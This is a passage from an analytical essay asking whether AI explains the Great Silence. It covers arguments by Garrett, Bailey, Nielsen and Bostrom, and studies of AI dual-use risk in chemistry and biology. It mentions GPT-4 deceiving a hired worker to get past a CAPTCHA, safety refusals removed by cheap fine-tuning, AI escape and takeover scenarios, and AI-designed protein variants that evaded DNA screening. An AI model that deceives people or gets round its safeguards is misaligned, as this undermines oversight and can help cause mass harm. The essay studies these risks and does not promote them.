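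His conclusion avoids the difficulty by having the machines die too. In The Conversation, he describes rival military systems destroying a whole civilization, including themselves. That would leave nothing for us to detect, but he can then keep only part of his third premise, because a superintelligence that releases a virus to remove its makers has no obvious reason to die with them. The explanation then requires that nearly every civilization has a war that kills every person and every capable machine before any of them leaves the planet for good.

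Ivliev, an independent researcher, accepts that AI may be deadly but argues that, to be the Great Filter, it would have to destroy civilizations before their machines can build, launch and repair an industry beyond the home planet with little help. After that, he argues, spreading takes so few resources and is so useful that at least some civilizations would do it. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could gather within hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would send a probe to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems he counts within 100 light-years. Even a cautious civilization might do this as insurance.

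Ellery similarly argues that a filter cannot explain the silence if it strikes after a civilization has built self-copying probes. He also expects humanity to develop such probes soon, possibly before it has engines that could take them to another star. Since the probes need capable AI to work, the technology that threatens a civilization in Garrett's account would also let it spread. To explain the silence, the catastrophe would have to happen after the first AI able to end a civilization and before the first industry able to outlive the home planet, and that period could be short.

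### Bailey's argument

Bailey tries to show that civilizations should be common, which Garrett assumes. He relies on the Copernican principle, that we should treat Earth as a typical rocky planet unless we have evidence to the contrary. As support, he cites the many planets of roughly Earth's size that astronomers have found at distances from their stars where water could be liquid. He reasons that Earth would be an extraordinary exception if life rarely started or rarely became intelligent, so he looks for the filter among later catastrophes. He also adds a Doomsday calculation based on how many humans have lived so far.

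The principle does not support this conclusion, because observers only ever find themselves where life succeeded, whether intelligence arose on one habitable planet in ten or on one in a billion billion. Life's early start on Earth is weak evidence for the same reason. Earth may be typical of planets with observers and still be very unusual among rocky planets. Surveys have shown that rocky planets are common, but they have not found life on any.

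Bailey explains this kind of selection effect himself, in connection with asteroids. Nobody can find the crater of an impact that prevented humans from existing, so the geological record makes such impacts look rarer than they are. He puts this as an equation, where C is a past catastrophe and q is the chance that humans would exist despite it:

P(C, given that we exist) = q × P(C) / (q × P(C) + 1 − P(C))

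If a catastrophe had an even chance of happening, and humans would exist after only one in ten such catastrophes, then the fact that we are here lowers the chance that it happened to about 9 per cent. Judging from our own past, we would therefore greatly underestimate the danger. We would underestimate the difficulty of starting life in the same way, but Bailey does not extend the argument that far.

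He tries to avoid the problem by describing the filter as an event that usually prevents intelligent life from emerging, rather than as a highly improbable step. He calls the two descriptions logically equivalent, yet holds that only the improbable step violates the Copernican principle. If they are equivalent, both make Earth an exception, since intelligent life did emerge here.

His next step, from natural to human-made causes, is better supported. He cites a 2019 study that puts the yearly chance of human extinction from all natural causes below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. At the lower figure, natural disasters would end only about 0.2 per cent of civilizations in the 200 years Garrett allows them. That is far too few for a late filter, so if the filter lies ahead, its cause is probably artificial. But the study covers only dangers to a species that already exists, not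 how hard it was for that species to evolve.

Bailey also supports the same step with a weaker argument, that natural disasters are less likely to be the filter because the record understates how often they happen. This is backwards, since disasters that are more frequent than they look would be better candidates.

He then chooses AI by elimination. He expects the filter to strike too fast for a civilization to respond, which counts against climate change. Nuclear weapons seem unlikely to him because they need rare expertise, governments fear retaliation, and humanity has already survived them. The last reason is subject to the selection effect he himself describes, since people killed in a nuclear war would not be around to assess the risk. He also doesn't consider engineered pathogens. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) applies Bostrom's two conditions for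 a technological filter to them. In one of its examples, half of all civilizations stop communicating within about 700 years, and after 56,000 years only one in 10²⁴ still communicates. That would be slow enough for many to settle other planets first, but it shows that AI is not the only technology that fits Bailey's description.

Bailey supports his claim by comparing advanced AI to a second intelligent species. Modern humans interbred with the Neanderthals, killed some of them, and ended up as the only human species. Bailey suspects that there is room for only one most intelligent species. He answers the objection that an AI might be friendly with two ideas from Bostrom, that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, and that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as survival, resources and power. He cites as an early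 sign of trouble a safety test in which the language model GPT-4 pretended to have a vision impairment so that a hired worker would solve a test meant to keep out robots.

These are serious reasons to worry about AI, but they make AI a worse explanation for the silence. The humans who displaced the Neanderthals went on to occupy nearly every part of the Earth. An AI that sought resources and power would have a motive to spread to other stars, whatever it had done to its makers.

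The same problem affects the evidence that Bailey says would strengthen his case, the discovery of an alien AI with no sign of the species that built it. He imagines such machines moving through the cosmos and destroying any biological rivals they notice. But those machines would be expanding, so finding them would show that at least one lineage had got past the filter, even if AI had replaced its makers.

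Wilman and colleagues think the meaning of such a discovery would depend on how far superintelligence is from present technology. If it is close, finding alien machines would be reassuring, because it would show that others had got beyond humanity's stage. If it is much more advanced, the transition to it might be the filter, and finding machines without living makers would be a sign of how dangerous that transition is.

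### How the case has changed since 2024

Wilman and colleagues reply that Garrett's calculation has little to do with AI in particular. Nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or a combination of them could also end civilizations within 200 years, and N would be the same. They agree that superintelligence might threaten humanity within a few centuries, but find the consequences for the Great Filter "less clear-cut". Many researchers expect any aliens we meet to be machines, and whether machines would also destroy themselves is a much more speculative question.

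Garrett has since given the same numbers a different meaning. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, replaces the lifetime L with a detection window, the period in which a civilization uses technology that we can detect. If technology improves at a steady exponential rate α, the window is:

τ = (1/α) × ln(Kmax/Kmin)

Here Kmin is the level of technology at which a civilization becomes detectable, and Kmax is the level at which it moves on to something we cannot recognise with our instruments. He assumes that Kmax is a million times Kmin, or about twenty doublings. If technology doubles every 25 years, a civilization is detectable for about 500 years. If it doubles every five years, his figure for the early AI era, that falls to about 100 years. Machines that doubled their technology every year would be detectable for only about 20 years.

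He then writes N ≈ 0.01 × τ and finds that a window of 100 to 200 years gives one or two detectable civilizations, as before. In the 2024 paper the window closes because AI destroys the civilization, while in the 2025 paper it closes because AI helps the civilization advance beyond what we can detect. Garrett says this later explanation does not point to "rarity or self-destruction", and civilizations may be abundant and very long-lived. The same calculation fits both explanations, so it cannot be evidence for either.

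Garrett (2026) repeats the newer argument in *SETI's blind spot*. In *Science or just fiction* (2026), a University of Manchester interview, he says his favourite theory is that life is out there but beyond our reach for now. He now explains the silence mainly by what our instruments miss, but he has not withdrawn his warning about AI. *Blink and you'll miss it* cites the 2024 paper on the chance that humans lose control, and ends with the question of whether human intelligence will still be around when the search succeeds. Bailey does not appear to have revised his argument.

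The newer explanation accounts for why we don't detect radio signals or other technologies that a civilization might abandon. But Garrett expects the waste heat of vast structures to remain detectable whatever technology produces it, and he urges astronomers to look for it. If long-lived civilizations are abundant, he still has to explain why none has built such structures across a galaxy or settled ours.

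## The argument that benefit and destructive power rise together

Garrett and Bailey give reasons why AI might destroy a civilization, but they don't explain why it would destroy careful civilizations as reliably as careless ones. An argument by the physicist Michael Nielsen might explain this. He thinks the danger lies in what there is to discover about the world, which building AI systems more carefully can't change. Nielsen is mainly concerned with humanity's future rather than the Great Silence, but his argument could apply to other civilizations because they would be exploring the same laws of nature.

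### Nielsen's premises

Nielsen set out the argument in a talk, *ASI existential risk* (2025), whose title uses the common abbreviation for artificial superintelligence, and developed it in another, *Which Future?* (2026). It has four premises:

1. A deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual-use.
2. AI speeds up that understanding, and lowers the skill and money people need to apply it.
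3. Safeguards on a single AI system do not change what there is to discover.
4. Defences do not automatically improve as fast as people discover new threats.

If all four hold, a civilization with superintelligence could find dangerous technologies faster than it can protect itself against them, even if its leading AI systems do exactly what their makers want.

Nielsen's main example of dual-use understanding is biology. Some gene therapies use modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells, so their designers have to learn what lets a virus evade the immune system and what makes it harmful. Someone who can adjust these properties to make a virus safer can often adjust them to make it more dangerous. Nielsen admits that this is a rule of thumb and that it doesn't fit nuclear weapons, which depend on the abrupt start of a runaway chain reaction. In that case, the benefits and the danger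 both came from quantum mechanics.

Designing a virus or a nuclear weapon has always taken considerable expertise and resources. Nielsen expects superintelligence to greatly reduce the need for both. He adds that anyone who can build one superintelligence could then run a million of them, each a thousand times faster.

AI companies train their systems to refuse dangerous requests, but Nielsen thinks this protection is unstable. It is cheap to remove. With a few hundred dollars of extra training, the biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues made an openly available language model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. Some groups will not want the protection, including armed forces and people who believe AI should seek the truth without limits. An accurate understanding of the world is also an easier goal for engineers than a set of refusals, because people disagree about what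 is too dangerous to reveal.

He compares a safe AI system to a safe match. Societies protect themselves from fire by using fire-resistant materials, watching for fires and enforcing building codes, rather than by designing matches that can't burn houses down. A match costs about a cent, but in 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire safety and still lost $55 billion to fires.

### Recipes for ruin

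Nielsen defines a recipe for ruin as a technology that is cheap and easy to make and use, and that could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. Nobody knows of one, but his candidates include an engineered virus and mirror bacteria. These hypothetical bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and immune systems might fail to recognize them.

Another candidate starts from an easily made nuclear bomb. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a method so simple that he was unwilling to explain it. After McPhee published the remark in 1974, at least two people worked out plausible designs of their own. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, probably because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to obtain.

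The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is scarce material, not energy. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that a one-kiloton explosion releases about 4 trillion joules, which would cost roughly $50,000 as wholesale electricity. The American B83 bomb costs even less, at about $8,000 per kiloton. Other dangerous technologies may have no comparable obstacle.

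A recipe for ruin could also stay hidden until a civilization learned enough to find it. Nielsen imagines a planet whose atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which normally puts fires out, and whose sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. But magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so once the inhabitants' chemists could make a little oxygen and a strong spark, any of them could set the planet's surface alight. The inhabitants would have had no warning, because they would never have seen a fire.

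Much of the writing on AI and extinction, including part of Bailey's argument, concerns machines that escape human control. Nielsen takes this danger seriously but treats it as a special case of a larger one. He thinks the larger danger depends on how much destructive power exists, whether people or machines wield it. A civilization that kept perfect control of its AI could still destroy itself if a cult or an army used that AI to find a recipe for ruin.

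Nielsen thinks the focus on rogue machines has done harm. People who find them implausible often dismiss the whole danger. Meanwhile, researchers who make AI more obedient also make it easier to sell, which speeds up its development. Critics replied that uncontrolled superintelligence would obviously be dangerous. Nielsen agrees, but says controlling AI is only part of making it safe. He also concedes that the first superintelligence would probably cost too much to count as a recipe for ruin, though he expects cheaper ones to follow.

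### Bostrom's urn

Nielsen's argument builds on a more general idea from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Humanity has not yet drawn a black one, and Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than wise policy.

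He illustrates the idea with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and imagines that anyone could have set one off with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard would have wanted other physicists to keep quiet, but to persuade them he would have had to tell them why. If the government had banned nuclear physics, students shut out of the field would have guessed the reason. Many cities would have been destroyed before the government could confiscate all the glass and batteries. Even after a total collapse, survivors would have remembered the method or rediscovered it once they could make glass and electricity. A black ball like this could permanently end a civilization by destroying it each time it recovered.

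The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they sufficiently leave what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

- Limited policing: states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
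- Limited global governance: states have no reliable way to solve problems that require all of them to cooperate, especially when national security is at stake.
- Diverse motives: many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

One of Bostrom's four types of vulnerability is Type-1, or "easy nukes", in which mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who would choose to cause it (the "apocalyptic residual") almost certainly will. The number of people who have the ability matters as much as the damage each can do. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the means, and a thousand people have the means, the chance that any of them will do it is only about one in a thousand. If ten million people have the means, about ten will do it, and one would be enough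 if the weapon were a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release.

In Type-2a, or "safe first strike", powerful actors have strong incentives to cause the destruction. By the mid-1960s, both the United States and the Soviet Union could retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because missile submarines were hard to find. If submarines had been easy to track, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and either side could have started a war out of fear of the other.

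In Type-2b, or "worse global warming", many people each do a little damage that adds up to devastation, so no single powerful actor is needed. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive to greenhouse gases that ordinary driving and farming would have warmed the planet by 15 or 20°C.

Type-0, or "surprising strangelets", is an accident. A physics experiment might start a process that converts ordinary matter into a different form, called strange matter, and destroys the planet. Physicists consider this extremely unlikely, but they have missed dangers before. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in the bomb would not add to the yield.

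An accident can also result from rivalry. Physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom asks what the project's leaders would have done if the calculation had left a 1 per cent chance that it would. They might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first, which would make the case a Type-2a vulnerability. AI companies use similar reasoning today. Nielsen (2026), in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, a statement that replaced his withdrawn online textbook, quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as arguing that if one company does not build the technology, others will build it nearly as fast.

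Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the world isn't vulnerable. His hypothesis also includes disasters much smaller than a Great Filter would require. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of people today would leave about seven billion alive, and their descendants could still settle other planets. He also mentions a stricter version, which covers extinction and the permanent ruin of a civilization's future.

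### Three claims about dual use

Discussions of dual use often run together three claims:

- The same skill serves both beneficial and destructive ends.
- Benefit and destructive power grow at the same rate.
- The harm outweighs the good.

To test whether the same skills make AI both useful and dangerous, researchers could remove a model's hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge of dangerous viruses, and check whether its useful skills get worse. This is a stronger test than comparing models' scores on general tests with their scores on tests of hazardous knowledge. Models trained with more data and computing power tend to do better in many subjects at once, so both scores could rise together even if the hazardous questions required separate knowledge.

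The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on the genomes of many species, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants) from its training data. The model was extremely poor at generating viruses that infect humans, so general skill with genomes did not automatically include this dangerous skill. But the developers warned that further training might get around the precaution, and companies that design gene therapies have a commercial reason to do that training.

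The claim that benefit and destructive power grow at the same rate requires comparable measurements of both over time. Nielsen illustrates his argument with two curves, one for life-enabling technologies and one for destructive ones, but calls them aids to intuition rather than rigorous models. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. He had seen no data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He wrote before today's AI systems existed, so his objection has little bearing on their effect, but it still applies to the longer historical trend.

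Benefit and destructive power can move in opposite directions. The number of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,000 in 1986 and has since fallen, while computers, which depend on the same physics, have kept improving. But AI could be the Great Filter even if its destructive power lagged far behind its benefits for centuries, as long as that power eventually became great enough to end a civilization.

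Technology has so far done much more good than harm. Bostrom notes that the world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and that incomes and life expectancy have risen over the past two centuries. Nielsen agrees that the benefits have mostly been worth the harm, but he regards the long-run balance as an empirical question about our universe that logic can't settle. Even a favourable record offers little protection against a black ball, because a technology could do more good than harm every year until the one in which it ended civilization.

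Nielsen's examples mainly support the claim that the same skill can be used for both benefit and destruction. His conclusion also requires that defences fail to keep up.

### The case that societies adapt

Nielsen considers the best reply to his argument to be that somebody still has to turn a virus design into a virus and release it. Governments can control the equipment, screen orders for dangerous genetic sequences, investigate suspects and use AI to help with all of this. Societies have generally allowed new technologies and dealt with the problems as they appeared. They agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50 in 50 years.

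Institutions can also improve, as they did when people developed the rule of law and democracy. Someone in 5000 BCE who heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power might have expected universal ruin, without foreseeing these changes. Nielsen accepts this point, but he thinks it would be foolish to assume governance will always improve in time.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make the case for adaptation even though they call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They argue that its effects will depend less on what it can do than on how fast people and organizations change. AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, for example, but clinical trials still take years. A weapon that needed scarce materials and repeated physical tests would face a similar delay.

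They also question forecasts in which AI rapidly improves itself. They see a growing gap between open-ended work and the tasks used in most evaluations of AI's ability to do AI research, which have results that are easy to check. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the trials as models improve.

Kapoor and his co-authors do not expect bottlenecks alone to keep people safe. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences, of which aligning AI systems is only one part. They consider resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part. Nielsen also wants to make the world around AI safer rather than rely on the systems themselves, but he is less confident that societies will have time to do it.

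Some obstacles to AI's benefits would not slow an attacker. Clinical trials delay a medicine until its makers show that it is safe and effective, but someone who wants to spread a disease needs no such approval. Slow institutions can even make matters worse, since hospitals and agencies that are slow to adopt AI for ordinary work may be just as slow to adopt it for defence. Shortages of materials such as enriched uranium protect better, because they slow everyone who wants a bomb.

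The evidence on how fast organizations adopt AI is also mixed. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that in safety-critical work, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. But *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) reports that AI is rapidly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks.

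Nielsen answers the case for adaptation by arguing that technology sometimes advances in sudden jumps. Admiral William Leahy, one of the most senior American officers of the Second World War, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he was speaking as an expert in explosives. He had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, but the bomb worked on principles outside his experience. If an expert can be this wrong about a technology that is almost ready, institutions may not start preparing in time.

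In November 2026 Nielsen added a thought experiment in which superintelligence makes technology advance a hundred times faster while society changes at its usual pace. At that speed, all the technological problems of the twentieth century, including hydrogen bombs, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change, would have arrived in 1901. Equally difficult sets would have followed in 1902 and 1903. People needed decades to build the institutions that deal with these problems, and Nielsen thinks a world under this much pressure would eventually have been liable to collapse.

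The blogger nescio13 (2026) replies in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* that societies managed several of these problems at the same time, despite deep political conflicts. But nescio13 thinks it helped that a few dominant powers respected science and could tell others what to do, and doubts that today's American leadership is up to the task. He or she also argues that much of the safety Nielsen attributes to markets, such as aircraft safety, comes from institutions that certify designs and investigate crashes.

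A hundredfold speed-up is an assumption rather than a forecast, and anyone who takes the bottlenecks seriously will doubt it. But even one jump could be enough if it led to a recipe for ruin. Only twelve years passed between Szilard's idea and the destruction of Hiroshima. Treaties have since helped to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but they could hardly have done so if a bomb could be made from just glass, metal and a battery.

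### From a vulnerable world to a silent galaxy

Taylor thought that every civilization must go through its own nuclear crisis. Those that fail destroy themselves, he told McPhee, and those that succeed "wind up cavorting all over the universe". If he was right that survivors spread across the universe, the Great Silence implies that there are hardly any of them.

AI could make survivors that rare by speeding up the draws from Bostrom's urn. If each powerful new technology has a 1 per cent chance of being a black ball, about 37 per cent of civilizations would survive 100 such technologies. About one in 23,000 would survive 1,000, and about one in 100 million would survive 1,830, which is roughly the survival rate that Garrett's figures require. At an ordinary pace of invention, a civilization might settle other planets long before it drew that many balls. If AI made invention much faster,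 the civilization might not have time.

This calculation assumes that every civilization faces the same odds each time, but the odds would probably vary. A recipe for ruin that depends only on physics would work everywhere, but many would depend on local conditions. The magnesium fire could not happen on Earth, and whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends on the immune systems of its hosts. If one civilization in a thousand lived on a world without a fatal recipe, those civilizations alone would be enough to produce signs we could detect.

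Other civilizations might escape because they are organized differently. Bostrom's default condition includes a "recognizably human" range of motives, and Nielsen notes that ideas such as governance and diverse motives might mean something very different for other forms of life. A species with no apocalyptic residual would not have to fear easy nukes, though it could still have a fatal accident. Some might also leave the default condition by developing much stronger policing and global governance, which is why Bostrom says a vulnerable world is not necessarily doomed.

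Unlike Garrett's and Bailey's arguments, Nielsen's gives a reason why machines might not outlive their makers for long. If AI wiped out humanity, he argues, its own civilization would have to defend itself against the same destructive technologies. Rival AI systems could then destroy one another before any of them left the planet for good. But a single AI system with no rivals would be at risk only from accidents. Even a divided machine civilization would need to survive only until it had spread to other stars, because a recipe that ruined one planet would not automatically reach the rest.

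## What chemistry and biology show

Nielsen supports his argument mostly with examples. Chemists and biologists have run experiments on dual use that show more precisely where AI helps, whom it helps, and what remains difficult.

### A drug-discovery model in reverse

In the best-known experiment, described in 2022, Fabio Urbina, of the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, and his colleagues changed the goal of MegaSyn, the company's software for inventing molecules. MegaSyn normally gives a molecule a lower score if its predicted toxicity is high, but the researchers made toxicity raise the score. In under six hours, MegaSyn proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The list included the nerve agent VX and many unknown molecules with even higher predicted toxicity.

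The experiment closely resembled the company's ordinary work. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the researchers had already used MegaSyn to look for medicines that act on the same molecular target as VX. Such medicines can help treat Alzheimer's disease.

Drug designers cannot easily do without this knowledge, because they have to identify poisonous molecules to avoid them. The review *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* describes models that detect likely damage to the heart or liver before a drug reaches patients. The developers of *SyntheMol-RL*, an AI system that designs antibiotics, used a similar model to score molecules' toxicity from 0 to 1. Anyone who can rank molecules this way can use the ranking to find the most toxic ones as well as the safest.

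Urbina and his colleagues did not make any of the new molecules, and they kept the structures secret. Another review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, points out that the team showed how easily someone could redirect the software, but not that the molecules were toxic. Predicting that a molecule is toxic also doesn't show whether anyone could manufacture, store or spread it.

von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that the world already has enough chemical agents. That is a good objection to the more alarming accounts. Would-be attackers already know about VX, and a list of other poisons doesn't supply them with ingredients or a laboratory. The experiment is strong evidence that one skill can serve two ends, and weak evidence that AI has made chemical attacks easier.

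### Viruses written by AI

Biologists have gone further and built what their models designed. In September 2025, a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research non-profit, posted *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, which reported the first working virus genomes composed by AI. The journal Science published it in August 2026. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect only bacteria. Doctors hope to use them against infections that antibiotics no longer cure, but bacteria can become resistant to a phage too. A mixture of several phages would be harder to resist.

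The team started from a phage called ΦX174, which infects the bacterium *E. coli* and has a genome of only about 5,400 DNA letters. They used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text. The models produced thousands of candidate genomes, and the researchers used other software to select the most promising. CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, gives the numbers:

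| Stage | Genomes |
|---|---|
| Designs selected for the laboratory | 302 |
| Successfully built | 285 |
| Able to stop *E. coli* growing | 16 |

Despite that low success rate, a mixture of the new phages overcame *E. coli* that had evolved resistance to ΦX174, while a comparable mixture of natural phages did not. But the team used a harmless laboratory strain and has not tested the phages as a treatment in patients.

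The working phages did not come from AI alone either. Simon Jackson, who leads a phage-therapy group at Waikato University, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* that half of them had acquired mutations, so evolution had apparently helped to correct the designs. The designs closest to natural genomes worked 46.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.6 per cent for all designs.

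Longer genomes are likely to be much harder to design. Phages that attack some of the most troublesome hospital bacteria have genomes roughly ten times as long as that of ΦX174. If each ΦX174-length stretch of such a genome had an independent 5.6 per cent chance of working, all ten stretches would work in only about one design in three trillion. With a 46.2 per cent chance, they would all work in about one in 2,300. The real odds will differ, since the parts of a genome depend on one another and models improve, but this calculation shows why CAS expects laboratory work, rather than computing, to be the main obstacle.

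Experts disagree about how dangerous this is. Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University, considers the risk lower than with ordinary chatbots, because researchers must test designs one by one and few of them work. The low success rate is only partly reassuring, since one success in 18 was enough for the Stanford team. But their test was unusually easy because they could see in a dish whether a phage killed bacteria. No such test would show whether a new virus could spread among people.

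Brian Hie, who led the work, argues that natural pathogens are a greater risk than AI designs because they are easier to obtain and produce, according to Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026). He also expects tools like Evo 2 to help defend against natural pandemics and deliberate attacks, and he has made the model free for anyone to download.

Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University are more worried. In a commentary reported by CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*, they warn that people can now write viral genomes with AI but lack adequate rules for doing so safely. They think nobody should use the method to write genomes for viruses that infect people, animals or plants, and they want developers to leave sensitive viral sequences out of training data. Their warning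 is mainly about what the method could do once it improves, while Hie's comparison concerns the risk today.

### Screening orders for DNA

A design on a computer can't infect or poison anyone until somebody makes it. Scientists usually order the DNA they need from specialist companies, which check orders for genes from dangerous organisms or for toxins. This gives biology a weaker version of the choke point that enriched uranium provides for nuclear weapons.

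The checking software mostly looks for similarity to known dangerous sequences. Modern protein-design tools can rewrite a protein's sequence while keeping its shape, and perhaps its function, the same. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used openly available AI tools to generate more than 75,000 such variants of hazardous proteins, and found that the software could not reliably recognize them.

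The researchers then helped to repair the software before telling the public about the problem. They worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organizations and others, according to *When AI Meets Biology* by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and one of the researchers. Companies around the world have since adopted the repairs. The repaired software detects far more of the variants, especially those most likely to keep working, but still misses a small fraction. A non-profit organization now decides which scientists may see the sensitive data.

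Nobody made the proteins, so the study does not show how many would have been dangerous, and some may have been impossible to produce. Producing a useful amount of a working toxin also takes expertise, equipment, time and money, as Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes*. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins, would like to see laboratory tests but thinks the treaties against biological weapons might forbid them.

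This is one of the few cases in which a defence against an AI-enabled threat has visibly caught up, and it weakens any version of Nielsen's argument in which defenders always lose. But conditions favoured the defenders, who found the gap themselves, had months to work on it in secret, and could close most of it by updating software. Casadevall asked which other vulnerabilities nobody has found yet. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (2026) argues that biosecurity tools must evolve continuously, as software does. Screening also protects people only from attackers who order from a company that screens.

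Few people seem to be trying to get past the screening of DNA orders. James Diggans, head of biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, said the company had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. He thinks the number of people who really want to misuse the technology may be close to zero. If he is right, Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" is tiny. But a company can report only the orders that look suspicious, and one attacker might be enough to cause a pandemic.

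### Virology tests and trials with novices

Most of the evidence that AI helps people acquire dangerous skills comes from written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, covers the practical problems virologists face when experiments go wrong. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model taking the test must pick out all the true ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best AI model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, even in their own specialities.

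Zhang and colleagues then studied what happens when people with little biological training use such models. They gave 57 novices difficult problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for some of them. The novices were about four times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone. Experts working without AI had also taken four of the tests, and the novices with AI outscored them on three. The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Nearly 90 per cent of the novices said they had little difficulty obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

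The largest hands-on trial had a very different result. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models, with some of the models' safety filters switched off. The participants worked without human guidance on tasks resembling the steps needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type used in gene therapy.

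The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only four people with AI and five without it finished the core tasks, so the trial was too small to show much about the overall effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

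Other measurements suggest AI helped a little. People with AI finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

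*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, shows that bad advice was part of the problem. For this analysis, researchers from the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' chats and lab notebooks. In the DNA task, 60 people with AI got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, so their lack of practical skill seemed to be the main obstacle.

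The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt, and four others used the wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent if all 56 had started with a good plan. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and they expect future trials to show more benefit.

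Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported stronger effects. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models are up to 90 per cent better than human experts at helping people fix laboratory experiments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes a separate comparison, in which non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. AISI also says its internal studies found that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with AI. Writing a workable plan is only part of the work, so these results conflict less with the 2025 trial than they seem to.

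### Why test scores and laboratory results differ

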